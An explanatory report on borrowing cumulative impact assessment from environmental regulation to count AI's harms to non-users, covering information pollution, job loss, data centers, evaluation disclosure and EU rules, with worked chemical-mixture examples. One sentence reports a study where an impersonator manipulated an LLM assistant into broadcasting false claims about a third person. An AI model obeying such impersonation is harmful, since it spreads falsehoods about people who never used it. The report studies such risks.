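# Cumulative impact assessment and the harms of AI to people who never use it

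## Who is harmed by AI without using it, and what does it mean to count those harms together?

Cumulative impact assessment is a family of methods from environmental regulation for judging the combined burden that many sources place on one population. Suppose three factories surround a neighborhood where people fall ill when the air holds more than 10 units of soot. The law lets each factory add up to 8 units, and each adds 6. Every factory complies, and none would make anyone sick by itself, but together they expose residents to 18 units, which makes them ill.

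Harms from artificial intelligence (AI) may add up in the same way. One company that fills a website with unreliable machine-written articles does little damage to public knowledge, but thousands of companies doing so may do a great deal, and many of the readers will never have used an AI program. It is an open question whether the environmental methods can help evaluate such harms. The answer depends partly on a vocabulary that regulators developed for chemicals.

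### How regulators describe a combined burden

A stressor is anything that can damage the health or well-being of the people it reaches, such as soot or chronic poverty. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists psychosocial stressors alongside physical, chemical and biological ones in its *Guidelines for Cumulative Risk Assessment Planning and Problem Formulation* (2025), which it wrote for its own risk assessors. Exposure is the contact between a stressor and a person or population, and assessors measure it by amount, frequency and duration. A factory upwind of an empty desert exposes nobody, even if it emits as much as a factory beside a school.

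Vulnerability is a characteristic of a person or population that makes the same exposure do more damage. Some vulnerabilities are intrinsic, such as age or genetic conditions, and others are external, such as income, nutrition, workplace, and earlier exposures. In the example, two towns with 9 units of soot each are both below the danger level, but if one town's residents are elderly and live hours from a clinic, it will have more sick people.

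The baseline is the condition against which an assessor measures a change, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose a fourth factory applies for a permit and would add 2 units of pollution to air that already contains 18. Measured against today's air, that is an 11 percent rise, which a permitting board might easily approve. If the baseline is the air before any factory came, the board would instead consider the new total of 20 units, which is twice the level at which people fall ill. In practice, siting an eighth facility in a community that already has seven is often easier than siting a first in a community that has none, according to a passage from EPA's strategic plan reproduced in the agency's *Interim Framework for Advancing Consideration of Cumulative Impacts* (2024).

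An impact assessment is a structured study of the likely effects of an action, usually a proposal that an authority must decide on, such as a road, a mine or a permit. The assessor ordinarily works out what one source adds, but in a cumulative assessment the assessor works out everything that affects a population. This includes existing, planned and future actions, according to the University of Kansas' *New report presented to EPA evaluates future of ‘cumulative impact assessment’*. The idea entered US environmental review rules in the late 1970s.

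EPA assessors traditionally began with a chemical and estimated whom it would hurt. EPA now also allows a cumulative assessment to begin with an illness in a community and look for the stressors that might explain it. Researchers in NoMiracle, a European Union project on chemical mixtures, studied "the chemical" and then "chemical cocktails" for years before similarly concluding that the proper focus was the organism, population or ecosystem that receives the mixture. Counting harms together mostly means starting with a person or population and including every harm that reaches them, whatever its source.

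Adding up the entries is harder than the soot example suggests. The figure of 18 assumes that the effects are additive, meaning that the combined effect equals the sum of the separate ones. Combined effects can also be larger than that sum (synergistic) or smaller (antagonistic). Under EPA's glossary, the three factories are not a cumulative case, because only one stressor is present. The agency calls exposure to one stressor from all its sources aggregate exposure, and reserves cumulative exposure for several stressors. Applied to AI, a thousand publishers of bad machine-written text create an aggregate problem, while a town that loses its translators' jobs and its reliable local news at the same time has a cumulative one.

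### Cumulative risk and cumulative impact

Regulators use "cumulative risk" and "cumulative impact" for different things. Cumulative risk is the combined risk to health from several stressors. An assessor might estimate how many extra cases of asthma occur in a neighborhood where people breathe both soot and sulfur dioxide. Cumulative impact is the total effect of all stressors on a population over time, including the effects of past actions. An assessment of cumulative impact in the same neighborhood would also consider soil contaminated by a former tannery, poverty, the lack of a clinic, and which households are most affected. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, a risk assessor calculates the combined risk, while an impact analyst examines how it is distributed across a person's life and across populations, places and periods.

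EPA used Houston's Ship Channel, an industrial waterway lined with refineries, freeways and homes, to illustrate what a single-pollutant study leaves out. Air pollution there is among the highest in the city, and summer temperatures and the lifetime cancer risk from polluted air are above the city's average. Hurricanes threaten the chemical plants beside the houses, and most of the residents are African American or Latino.

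The narrower method requires stronger evidence. To quantify a combined risk, assessors need to know how the stressors jointly contribute to a common health outcome, for example that several pesticides act on the body in the same way. EPA acknowledges that such data can't capture some burdens, such as poor nutrition and limited access to health care, and allows assessors to describe these qualitatively or semiquantitatively. A faked photograph and a lost job have no shared mechanism of toxicity, so cumulative impact is the more plausible model for AI, though it is also looser. EPA defines cumulative impacts as a "totality" of exposures and effects, but tells its staff that an assessment need not identify or measure them all and can focus on those most relevant to the decision.

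Cumulative impact assessment also counts benefits. EPA's web page *Cumulative Impacts Explained* describes an assessment of how stressors affect groups "in both positive and negative ways". The National Academies' *State of the Science and the Future of Cumulative Impact Assessment*, which EPA commissioned, proposes a clearer division between stressors, which undermine health and well-being, and resources, which promote them. Its committee also recommended a fifth and final step, monitoring what happens after the decision, and tried the whole procedure on eight cases, including the chemical fire in East Palestine, Ohio.

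These documents have lost much of their institutional backing. The risk guidelines became final in January 2025, but the 2024 framework was a draft open for comment until February 2025. EPA terminated its environmental justice advisory council in March 2025, and in November it directed the National Academies to stop work, which left the prepublication version of their report as the final one. The definitions in these documents are still the most careful ones available.

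### People outside the transaction

Economists classify harm to bystanders as an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction that produces it. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), a primer for the International Monetary Fund, explains the problem as prices that do not fully capture costs. For example, the price a factory and its customers agree on leaves out the harm to a neighbor who coughs because of the factory.

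Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, applied the idea to AI early in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They wrote that harms from AI systems are "likely to affect third parties". Biased software that scores defendants before trial is more likely to hurt the accused than the court that bought it. The people who gain from automation may be quite different from those it puts out of work. A badly designed system inside critical infrastructure could hurt a large part of society that never dealt with its maker. They predicted that companies will invest too little in preventing such harms because others bear them. They based this prediction on incentives rather than measurement, and noted that liability, regulation and the conscience of employees push the other way.

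A non-user is a person affected by an AI system who does not operate it, whether or not they know it exists. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes nearly the same distinction. Its *Appendix A*, which lists the parties involved in an AI system, describes end users as those who use the system for a purpose, while affected individuals and communities "do not necessarily interact" with it. Scholars of technology often use the word differently. In *Non-user*, Sweidan and Ejercito (2022) define it as someone who does not use a given product, either by choice, as in a boycott, or against their will, for lack of access or skill. This definition covers what a person abstains from or cannot get, so it can include people the product does not affect. Impact assessment is concerned only with those who are affected but have not been counted.

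### Four routes by which AI reaches non-users

Some people are harmed when someone else uses AI on them. For example, somebody feeds a stranger's photograph to an image generator and posts the result, or a landlord runs applicants through a screening program. In such cases one operator acts on one identifiable person, and the harm happens at a specific time.

The closest survey of this route covers assistants built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) screened 3,470 records and kept 58 studies in which an assistant designed around one user came to involve other people. These non-users don't directly operate the assistant, but they can become involved when it holds information about them, its sensors pick them up in a shared space, or its outputs and actions reach them. An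 agent with access to a man's mailbox, messages and calendar can piece together sensitive facts about his friends. A meeting note-taker captures everyone who speaks. In one of the studies, a person impersonating an assistant's owner got it to broadcast false claims about somebody else.

Across 118 instances of risk, Chen and colleagues made 123 assignments of people to roles and classed 23 of them, under a fifth, as indirect involvement: 8 through information and 15 through sensing. That share depends heavily on the classification, because the review counts another 41 assignments as direct involvement. These went to recipients and interlocutors, such as a colleague whom the assistant emails or the other side in a negotiation. Many of them never operated the assistant and would be non-users on the definition above. Including all 41 would raise the figure to 64 of 123, slightly more than half.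 Both figures reflect what researchers chose to write about, not how often people are harmed, and 30 of the 58 studies were preprints.

People who never use AI can be harmed when it degrades a shared resource they depend on, such as information. Information pollution is a fall in the quality or usability of shared information caused by the volume or unreliability of what people and machines add to it. Someone who avoids AI still reads product reviews, searches for medical advice and votes alongside neighbors who rely on the same information. No operator targets the victims, and no one has a list of them. Askell and colleagues gave reduced trust in online sources as an example of a harm so complex and diffuse that it could be difficult to hold any one company strictly liable for it. Attribution, which means finding out how much of a harm is due to a given source, is much easier for a faked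 photograph than for a general decline in trust.

**Selling one's work in a market that AI has changed.** Labor displacement is the loss of jobs, hours or earnings because AI does work that people used to do. A translator can lose work when her clients start using translation software, even if she never uses it herself.

Some economists would deny that the translator's loss is an externality. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites the economist Jean-Jacques Laffont's formal definition of an externality as an indirect effect on third parties that does "not work through the price system". Soot reaches the lungs without passing through any market, but the translator loses income because the price of translation falls, and her former clients keep the difference. The standard remedy for a negative externality is a tax that makes the polluter pay for the harm. Under Laffont's definition,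 the translator's loss does not justify such a tax, and it cannot by itself show that the economy is producing too much AI. But she has still lost the income, and a cumulative impact assessment counts burdens on people rather than market failures. The National Academies name unemployment and poverty among the factors that can make other impacts worse, and do not require that they arise outside the price system. Labor displacement therefore belongs in the assessment as an externality in the broader sense, with the reservation that it does not meet Laffont's definition.

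**Living near data centers.** AI runs in data centers, large buildings of servers that use large amounts of electricity and often water. People nearby may hear the cooling equipment, breathe generator exhaust and share a power grid with the data center. Of the four routes, this is the one environmental regulators already know how to study, because noise and exhaust are familiar stressors and the exposed people live in a known place. EPA acknowledges that its methods are better developed for decisions about particular places than for national rules. Those methods may be harder to apply to translators displaced by AI, who may live in forty countries.

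### Hard cases for the definition

An employee who uses an AI program because her manager orders her to is still a user. Any harm that using it does to her, such as dulling a skill she values, falls outside a count of harms to non-users, although she had little more say in the matter than a bystander. But she is a non-user of the software that the personnel department uses to score her performance. Whether someone is a non-user therefore depends on the system in question, so it would be a mistake to divide the public into users and non-users and add up the harms to the second group.

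A reader who does not know that a machine wrote an article is still a non-user, since somebody else ran the system. A person is harder to classify when a search engine answers her query with a machine-written summary she never requested, because she literally set the model going by typing the query. Sweidan and Ejercito observe that who counts as a non-user depends on how one defines the user. If setting off a model counts as use, the number of non-users falls as companies build AI into ordinary products, even if nobody chooses to start using it. An assessor who wants to compare one year with another would have to fix the definition in advance or record people's choices separately from their use.

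Some non-users benefit from AI. A patient may be diagnosed early because of software that only her radiologist operates, and a pedestrian may survive because a car braked automatically. Both are affected, so both count as non-users under the definition. Askell and colleagues treat such benefits as positive externalities, which companies will tend to undersupply for the same reason that they oversupply harm. Leaving these gains out would make AI's overall effect look worse than it is. It seems fair to subtract gains from losses within one person's life. The translator, for example, pays less for other services that AI has made cheaper, and her total should include that. Doing the same across people is contentious. Cost-benefit analysts routinely set one person's gain against another's loss, but a cumulative assessment is meant to show where burdens collect, and a net figure for the whole population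 would hide that.

### Chosen and imposed risk

A person consents to a risk when she knows roughly what it is and accepts it although she could have refused without great hardship, as a mountaineer does. The family between the three factories does not consent unless they could easily move and someone has told them about the air. Most risks fall somewhere between these cases. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. Askell and colleagues use this case to distinguish consumers from everyone else on the road. The drivers had not agreed to faulty brakes, so their consent was weak, but they had chosen the car. Buyers who learn that a product is dangerous can refuse it or pay less, which gives its maker a reason to be careful. A pedestrian can sue after an injury but cannot put the same pressure on the maker beforehand by refusing to buy.

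Non-users of AI lack different parts of consent depending on how the harm reaches them. The subject of a faked image usually learns of it afterward, if at all. Nobody could ask every reader of the internet for permission to add AI-generated text to it, and a reader who objected would have no alternative internet to use. A translator who loses a client to AI knows what is happening, but she has no part in the sale between that client and the software company. People near a proposed data center come closest to having a real say, because a local authority may hold a hearing, but a majority or a council then decides without needing each household's agreement.

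Designers have done little so far even for bystanders who are physically present. Chen and colleagues found a built or tested response for 32 of the 118 instances of risk, only a proposal for 70, and none for 16. The tested tools that bear on consent mostly limit capture, by filtering out incidental voices or cropping images. One tool, for shared headsets, requires confirmation before any picture goes to an outside server, but from the user, not the bystander. Real-time consent from bystanders, a visible sign of recording and a way to opt out remain suggestions. Some guidance for wearable devices relies on wearers to warn the people around them, but researchers have questioned how reliably wearers can do this.

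Imposing a risk on people without their consent is not always wrong. If everyone affected had to agree, nobody could drive past a house or open a shop next to a rival's. Societies commonly tolerate an imposed risk when it is small, when legitimate rules govern it, and when those who bear it impose similar risks on others. AI's defenders can argue that it meets each of these conditions, and for many uses they may be right. The argument that a risk is small is the weakest of the three when there are many sources, since each of the three factories could have truthfully made it. Reciprocity is also doubtful for someone who uses no AI, because she bears the risks without creating any, whereas a motorist is a pedestrian on other days. She may still share in the benefits, but how large a share would make the exchange fair is a moral judgment that can't be settled by adding up exposures.

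## Do current AI assessments count harm to people outside the system?

Developers and outside researchers test AI models and publish the results, and several laws require companies or public bodies to study how a system may affect people. Many of these assessments consider people outside the system, at least in principle. But almost all of them assess one system at a time, and very few cover information pollution or labor displacement.

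### What evaluators of AI models measure

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposes three layers of evaluation, because a model can produce falsehoods that nobody believes, or mislead a few users without damaging public knowledge. At the capability layer, testers examine the system alone, for instance by counting its factual errors. At the human interaction layer, they study whether users come to believe the errors, which depends on who the users are and whether the product labels machine-made content. At the systemic impact layer, they look for effects on public knowledge or trust in shared media, which depend on things outside any model, such as whether a country has working fact-checkers. The systemic layer is the most likely to cover people who never use AI but read what it has written. When the paper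 was written, most safety evaluators worked on capability.

The idea comes from safety engineering. Engineers used to test each component of a plant and judge the whole plant by the combined results. This failed once people and software began to interact in ways that no component test could reveal. The case for cumulative assessment is similar, but it concerns factories rather than components. In AI assessment, however, the whole is still one AI system and its surroundings.

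In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) made the first large survey of how much evaluators publish about these impacts. They collected 186 reports that developers issued when they released foundation models, which are general-purpose models not yet adapted to a particular use. They also collected 248 sources that appeared after release, 211 of them entirely the work of outsiders such as academics. They scored each developer's report from 0 to 3 in seven categories of social impact. A report earned 0 in a category if it contained no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, such as a statement that the company checks for bias, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly. For environmental and financial costs, a report could earn a 1 by naming the hardware, since a reader could estimate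 the cost from that.

Sixteen volunteers did the scoring. Of the 390 items that two people scored independently, 85 percent received the same score from both. The scale measures disclosure, not quality, so a badly designed bias test would earn a 3 if it were fully described.

| Category | Release reports with no evaluation (of 186) | Evaluations by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
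| Financial cost of the model | 54% | 164 |
| Environmental cost | 59% | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Conditions of data and moderation workers | 92% | 0 |

The last column has one entry for each model that an outside source evaluated, so a single paper can account for many entries. The two categories that developers neglect most concern people who often don't use the systems. A model may have memorized the personal details of someone who has never used a chatbot, and the workers who label training data and screen disturbing output help make a system without being its customers. The labor category covers only the working conditions of people in the AI supply chain, not job loss. Developers cover sensitive content best, and one interviewee thought that companies focus on it because toxic output threatens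 their reputation.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 on the scale, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of that gap comes from how the researchers collected their material. They gave a developer's report a zero on any topic it didn't cover, but they found outside evaluations by searching for each topic, so the ones they included already covered it. The 2.64 therefore measures how thoroughly outside evaluators report what they test, not how much they test. Outside evaluators also concentrate on popular American and Chinese models.

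Reporting on environmental impact has fallen sharply. The average score was 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022, 0.5 a year later, and 0.18 for the eleven models released in the third quarter of 2025. The mix of developers changed, which could by itself lower the average, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within single companies. Meta, for instance, described its bias tests in detail for its early language models but only vaguely for its latest. Across all developers, the average score for reporting on bias declined less steadily. It dropped to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and rose to 1.09 in the third, though the later figure covers only eleven models.

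Ten interviews help explain why companies report so little about these harms. An employee of one company told the researchers that evaluations tend to run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another called the environment "a touchy subject" on which companies prefer to report nothing. Other obstacles are practical. Nobody has agreed on how to evaluate several of the categories, and a developer that rents computing power may not learn where the data center is, which it needs to know to calculate emissions. The sample was small and came from the researchers' own contacts and people those contacts recommended. Three of the ten were academics or worked for a civil society group. Still, the interviews are consistent with the scores, since companies used to publish environmental figures and could presumably do so again.

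The taxonomy Reuel and colleagues used separates a model's properties from its effects on people and society, such as lost trust, inequality and changes in work. They deliberately scored only the properties, because a developer controls them and can often assess them before anyone has decided what the model is for. This choice is defensible, since nobody can tell from a model alone how many translators will lose clients. But a developer could score 3 in every category without having evaluated information pollution or labor displacement.

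Academic researchers have more freedom to study wider effects, and some do. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviews 1,291 studies, most published before 2025, and sorts them by whether the impact arises in the computing itself, in a particular application, or in the wider system. The last group covers indirect, long-term consequences of changes in behavior or institutions. For example, if AI makes trucks cheaper to run and companies respond by sending out more of them, the extra exhaust is a systemic effect.

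Only 11 percent of the 523 environmental studies considered systemic effects, while 58 percent looked at applications. This imbalance may make AI's environmental impact look better than it is. The impact was presented as positive in 92 percent of the application studies, compared with 53 percent of the systemic studies. Many application studies test tools built to help the environment, so positive results are to be expected.

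Studies of human well-being were broader, with 44 percent considering systemic effects, but more than half of all the well-being studies were conceptual and measured nothing. The conceptual share was 64 percent for studies of social cohesion, a category that includes misinformation. Only 1 percent of the well-being studies dealt with the social effects of computing, such as the burden on communities near AI infrastructure. A study can also consider systemic effects without assessing cumulative ones. For example, an economist can trace one effect of AI through an entire labor market without considering what else is happening to the same workers.

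### How impact assessment came to algorithms

An algorithmic impact assessment examines the effects of an automated system, usually before or during its deployment. It is modelled on environmental impact assessment. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to publish an environmental impact statement on major proposals. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), written for the AI Now Institute, a research group, proposed something similar for public agencies that want to use software in policing, schools or welfare.

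Under their proposal, an agency would first publish its definition of an automated decision system and describe each system it has or plans to acquire. It would then assess each system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to the affected communities, and explain how outside researchers could examine the system later. The public would then comment, and people who thought the assessment inadequate could challenge it. All of this would happen before the agency committed to a system, while objectors could still stop the purchase. The team also wanted to cover software donated to agencies. Palantir had given New Orleans police a data analysis platform for free, which made it less visible to the city council.

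This procedure mostly protects non-users, such as residents who live with the results of software that a police department operates. The proposal would also have produced a public list of every system in an agency, which a resident could have used to count the systems affecting her neighborhood. But none of the proposal's five main elements requires an agency to make that count or to consider what the systems do in combination, and the proposal doesn't cover private companies. Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* extended the idea to private industry by proposing a "human impact statement", since companies make many of the decisions that raise concerns about discrimination.

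Reisman and colleagues claimed only that environmental statements had made agencies more attentive to the environment and the public better informed, not that they had solved environmental problems. Critics doubted that even these benefits would carry over to AI. Environmental reviewers can draw on decades of agreed measures, such as the concentration of a pollutant in a river. In *Assembling Accountability*, a 2021 report for the research institute Data & Society, Moss, Watkins and colleagues argued that an "impact" is different from a harm. An impact is whatever an assessment process can measure and an authority has agreed to consider. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues made a similar argument in a paper that year.

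A company that assesses its hiring software will probably report how often the program selects men and women, because lawyers already have a test for that. But an applicant's main problem may be that every employer in town uses the same program and all of them have rejected her. The assessor has no established measure for this, so the report will probably omit it. Diffuse harms from many sources are especially hard to quantify, and information pollution is among the hardest.

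Another criticism is that the company that stands to profit from a system decides which harms to look for and how serious they are. The legal scholar Selbst expected private companies to treat assessments as exercises in compliance and avoiding liability. He still supported them because the documents could teach regulators how companies make decisions, even if the process did not change those decisions. Interviews by Reuel and colleagues support his pessimism about companies' motives.

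The practical argument for self-assessment is that outsiders often lack the data. Reuel and colleagues concluded that only developers can report with authority on where training data came from, what a model cost, and who moderated its content. But no single developer has the data to assess information pollution, because that harm depends on what everyone else publishes.

### What European rules cover

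The most developed legal requirements are in Europe. The table gives the position in late 2026 for four instruments.

| Instrument | Legal status | Non-users | Several systems together | Information quality | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights assessment (EU AI Act) | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Yes | No | No | Only software that manages or selects workers |
| Code of practice for general-purpose models (EU) | Voluntary, but the duties behind it have applied since August 2025 | Yes, through risks to society | Each provider assesses its own models | Mainly deliberate manipulation | Not a named risk |
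| Systemic risk assessments (EU Digital Services Act) | Binding on the largest platforms since 2023 | Yes | Yearly overview of recurring risks | Partly | No |
| Council of Europe method | Guidance without legal force | Yes | One question in the 2021 proposal | Possibly, under democracy | One question in the 2021 proposal |

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the European Union's main law on AI. In 2026 EU legislators amended it and postponed many of its requirements. The amending regulation appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reported in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and entered into force three days later. One reason for the delay was that standards bodies had missed their deadlines for the technical standards companies need to comply, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.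 In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argued that the amendment mostly provided more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so she would probably not welcome a further duty to assess cumulative effects.

Article 27 of the Act requires some organizations to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The duty falls on public bodies, on private providers of public services, and on banks and insurers that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. They must describe which people and groups the system is likely to affect, what harm could come to them, how staff will oversee the system, and what they will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. A city that screens benefit claims with software would have to consider the claimants, who never operate it. Osborne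 Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows that the organization can reuse parts of its data protection assessment and, in similar cases, rely on an earlier assessment.

Each assessment covers one system in one organization. If three agencies score the same claimant with three programs, she appears in three assessments, and no official has to combine them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that hires, promotes or dismisses people, but an employer who eliminates a job by automating the work has not used such software. Most private employers do not have to do an Article 27 assessment even for hiring software, though they must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Article 27 also does not require an assessment from someone who fills a website with unreliable machine-written articles.

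Separate rules require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks at Union level". The Act's definition is narrower than this phrase might suggest, because it ties systemic risk to the high-impact capabilities of these models. Information pollution from thousands of publishers using ordinary models could fall outside it. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code singles out four risks for assessment: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest to information pollution, but it concerns attempts to change what people think or do, whereas much pollution is produced only to earn advertising revenue. Developers who follow the code must also look for other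 systemic risks, so one could choose to study job loss.

The code has a weaker legal standing than an official standard. A company that meets a harmonized standard is legally presumed to comply with the law, and European Parliament Research points out that the code cannot provide this presumption. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. The duties have bound developers since August 2025, and the provision on fines for breaching them took effect a year later.

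The Digital Services Act, an EU law of 2022, comes closest to requiring assessment of the quality of public information. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including effects on fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections and public health. A distorted election affects voters who have never opened the platform, so the law extends to non-users. It also covers some AI content indirectly, because large search engines that send readers to small websites with machine-written articles must assess their risks, although the websites themselves need not.

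Each platform assesses only its own service. EU and national regulators publish a yearly report on the most prominent and recurring risks across platforms. This is the closest any of the EU instruments comes to a combined picture, but it collects what the companies found separately. A regulator could learn from it that ten platforms all consider disinformation a problem, but not how much disinformation a person who uses five of them encounters. The law's list of risks does not include job loss.

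The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, has a method for assessing AI that covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, submitted a detailed proposal for it in September 2021 and published it in 2022. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) has a project team first answer a long set of questions about the planned system and its setting. A digital form turns the answers into a report on which risks need closer study and how much the team should involve the people affected. The team and those people then judge how severe the possible harms are and agree on a plan to reduce them. Finally, the team assembles evidence that it has carried out the plan. In November 2024 a Council of Europe committee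 adopted a shorter methodology based on this work as non-binding guidance to accompany the organization's treaty on AI.

The one clear exception to assessing systems individually is a question in the Turing proposal, addressed to developers, about whether many similar systems together would displace labor. A team building translation software would have to consider the translators who lose work to all such products, even if its own program displaced few of them. In EPA's terms, this question is aggregate rather than cumulative, because it leaves out whatever else those translators face. The team would also find it hard to answer, because developers know their own product and perhaps its sales but rarely know how many clients have replaced translators with a rival's program. A government statistical office could find out much more easily.

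## How do regulators add up the effects of several chemicals?

The three factories in the soot example all emitted the same substance, so an assessor could add 6, 6 and 6. But most people take in many substances, and a milligram of one may do far more damage than a milligram of another. Toxicologists therefore convert each dose to a common scale before adding them. The conversion requires a lot of evidence, and the total is right only if the substances do not change one another's effects.

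### The hazard index

The usual scale is the reference dose, an estimate of how much of a chemical a person can take in every day for life without a likely risk of harm. To set one, toxicologists typically find a dose that does little or no damage to laboratory animals. They then divide it by safety factors, because people may be more sensitive than the animals and some people are more sensitive than others.

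The hazard quotient is a person's exposure to a chemical divided by the reference dose, the amount that regulators judge safe. A quotient of 0.6 means that the person takes in 60 percent of that amount. The hazard index is the sum of the quotients for several chemicals. Suppose a person's drinking water contains three solvents that can all damage the liver. The table gives doses in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per day.

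| Solvent | Her dose | Reference dose | Hazard quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 10 | 0.6 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Hazard index | | | 1.5 |

A regulator who checks the solvents one at a time will pass all three, since each quotient is below 1. But the quotients add up to 1.5, which is over the limit.

An index of 1.5 means only that this woman's combined exposure leaves a smaller safety margin than regulators want, so an assessor should look more closely. It does not mean that she will fall ill, or that her risk is 50 percent higher than someone else's, because the reference doses contain safety margins that differ from one chemical to the next. The assessor usually then calculates a separate index for each organ. If solvent C harmed the kidneys instead of the liver, her liver index would fall to 1.1 and her kidney index would be 0.4.

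### Dose addition and response addition

The hazard index is based on dose addition, a model for chemicals that act on the body in the same way. The model treats each chemical as a stronger or weaker version of the others. If 30 drops of poison A or 60 drops of poison B would cause a headache, then 15 drops of A taken with 30 drops of B should cause one too, because each supplies half of what is needed. In general, the effect appears when the fractions add up to 1, and the hazard index is the same sum with reference doses in place of harmful doses. Under dose addition, several chemicals can together make a person ill even if each would have been harmless alone at the same dose.

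Response addition, also called independent action, is a model for chemicals that cause harm in unrelated ways. Here the assessor combines probabilities instead of doses. If three chemicals make a person ill with probabilities p1, p2 and p3, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3).

If three chemicals have a 10, 20 and 5 percent chance of making a person ill, the chance of escaping all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 68.4 percent, so the chance of falling ill is 31.6 percent. Adding the three risks gives 35 percent, which counts some people more than once. The difference almost disappears when the risks are small. Three risks of 1 in 1,000, for example, combine to 2.997 in 1,000. Multiplying the chances this way assumes that a person who is sensitive to one chemical is no more likely to be sensitive to the others. If the same frail people are vulnerable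 to all three, fewer people fall ill than the calculation predicts.

The models differ most at low doses. If each chemical is below the level at which it has an effect, response addition predicts no harm, while dose addition may predict a good deal. The choice of model also affects what counts as synergy. Martin, Scholze and colleagues (2021), in *Ten years of research on synergisms and antagonisms in chemical mixtures*, looked at 34 mixtures that experimenters had judged by response addition. For 27 of them, dose addition would have predicted greater toxicity. By the reviewers' criteria, 21 of the mixtures were synergistic under response addition, but only 8 under dose addition.

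### A real case: phthalates

Phthalates are chemicals that make plastics flexible. They are found in flooring, adhesives, paint, cosmetics and food. Several lower testosterone in male fetuses, which can lead to malformed genitals and reduced fertility. Most of the evidence comes from rats, though testosterone plays the same role in the development of other mammals, including people.

EPA's *Technical Support Document for the Cumulative Risk Analysis of Di(2-ethylhexyl) Phthalate (DEHP)* (2025) combines six phthalates using relative potency factors, which express how strong each chemical is compared with a reference, called the index chemical. EPA chose dibutyl phthalate (DBP) as the index chemical because researchers had tested it at more low doses than DEHP, the other well-studied candidate. The agency pooled rat studies and estimated, for each phthalate, the daily dose that cuts testosterone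 in the fetal testes by 40 percent. That dose was 149 milligrams per kilogram of body weight for DBP and 90 for a phthalate called DCHP. Dividing 149 by 90 gives 1.66, so a milligram of DCHP counts as 1.66 milligrams of DBP. DINP, a much weaker phthalate, has a dose of 699 and a factor of 0.21.

The factors in the table are EPA's. The doses are invented, in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per day.

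| Phthalate | Relative potency factor | Dose | DBP equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBP | 1 | 20 | 20.0 |
| DEHP | 0.84 | 25 | 21.0 |
| DIBP | 0.53 | 10 | 5.3 |
| BBP | 0.52 | 10 | 5.2 |
| DCHP | 1.66 | 10 | 16.6 |
| DINP | 0.21 | 20 | 4.2 |
| Total | | 95 | 72.3 |

To judge the total, EPA starts with the dose of DBP that lowers testosterone in rat fetuses by 5 percent, takes the cautious end of the estimate, and converts it to a human dose of 2,100 micrograms. It wants people's exposure to be at least 30 times lower, or no more than 70 micrograms. The person in the example is just over that limit, although none of the six phthalates alone would take up even a third of it. EPA describes the limit as a "risk cup" that each chemical partly fills. Formally, it divides 2,100 by the total exposure and checks whether the result is below 30. This is equivalent to checking whether a hazard index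 is above 1.

The agency's scientific advisers generally supported the approach but found weak points. EPA's software offered only two simple curves to describe how testosterone falls as the dose rises, while the real data often follow an S shape. EPA responded by fitting more kinds of curves to individual studies and got mostly similar results. EPA also could not estimate a potency for BBP at small drops in testosterone, so it used the potency at a 40 percent drop and assumed that the same factor holds at lower doses. An older version of the software did produce estimates for a 5 percent drop, which gave DIBP a factor of 0.42 instead of 0.53, about a fifth lower. This error is tolerable for regulation because the safety factor of 30 is far larger.

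EPA used the factors somewhat differently from the table. Although this was the agency's showpiece of cumulative assessment, US chemical safety law required it to judge each phthalate individually. It therefore added a worker's exposure to one phthalate from a particular job to the population's background exposure to phthalates, which it estimated from urine samples collected for a national health survey. For workers who handle several phthalates on the job, it mostly described where this was likely. Its advisers had warned against adding up exposure estimates from separate evaluations that used different statistical methods, and EPA thought that building credible combined scenarios would be laborious, if it was possible at all.

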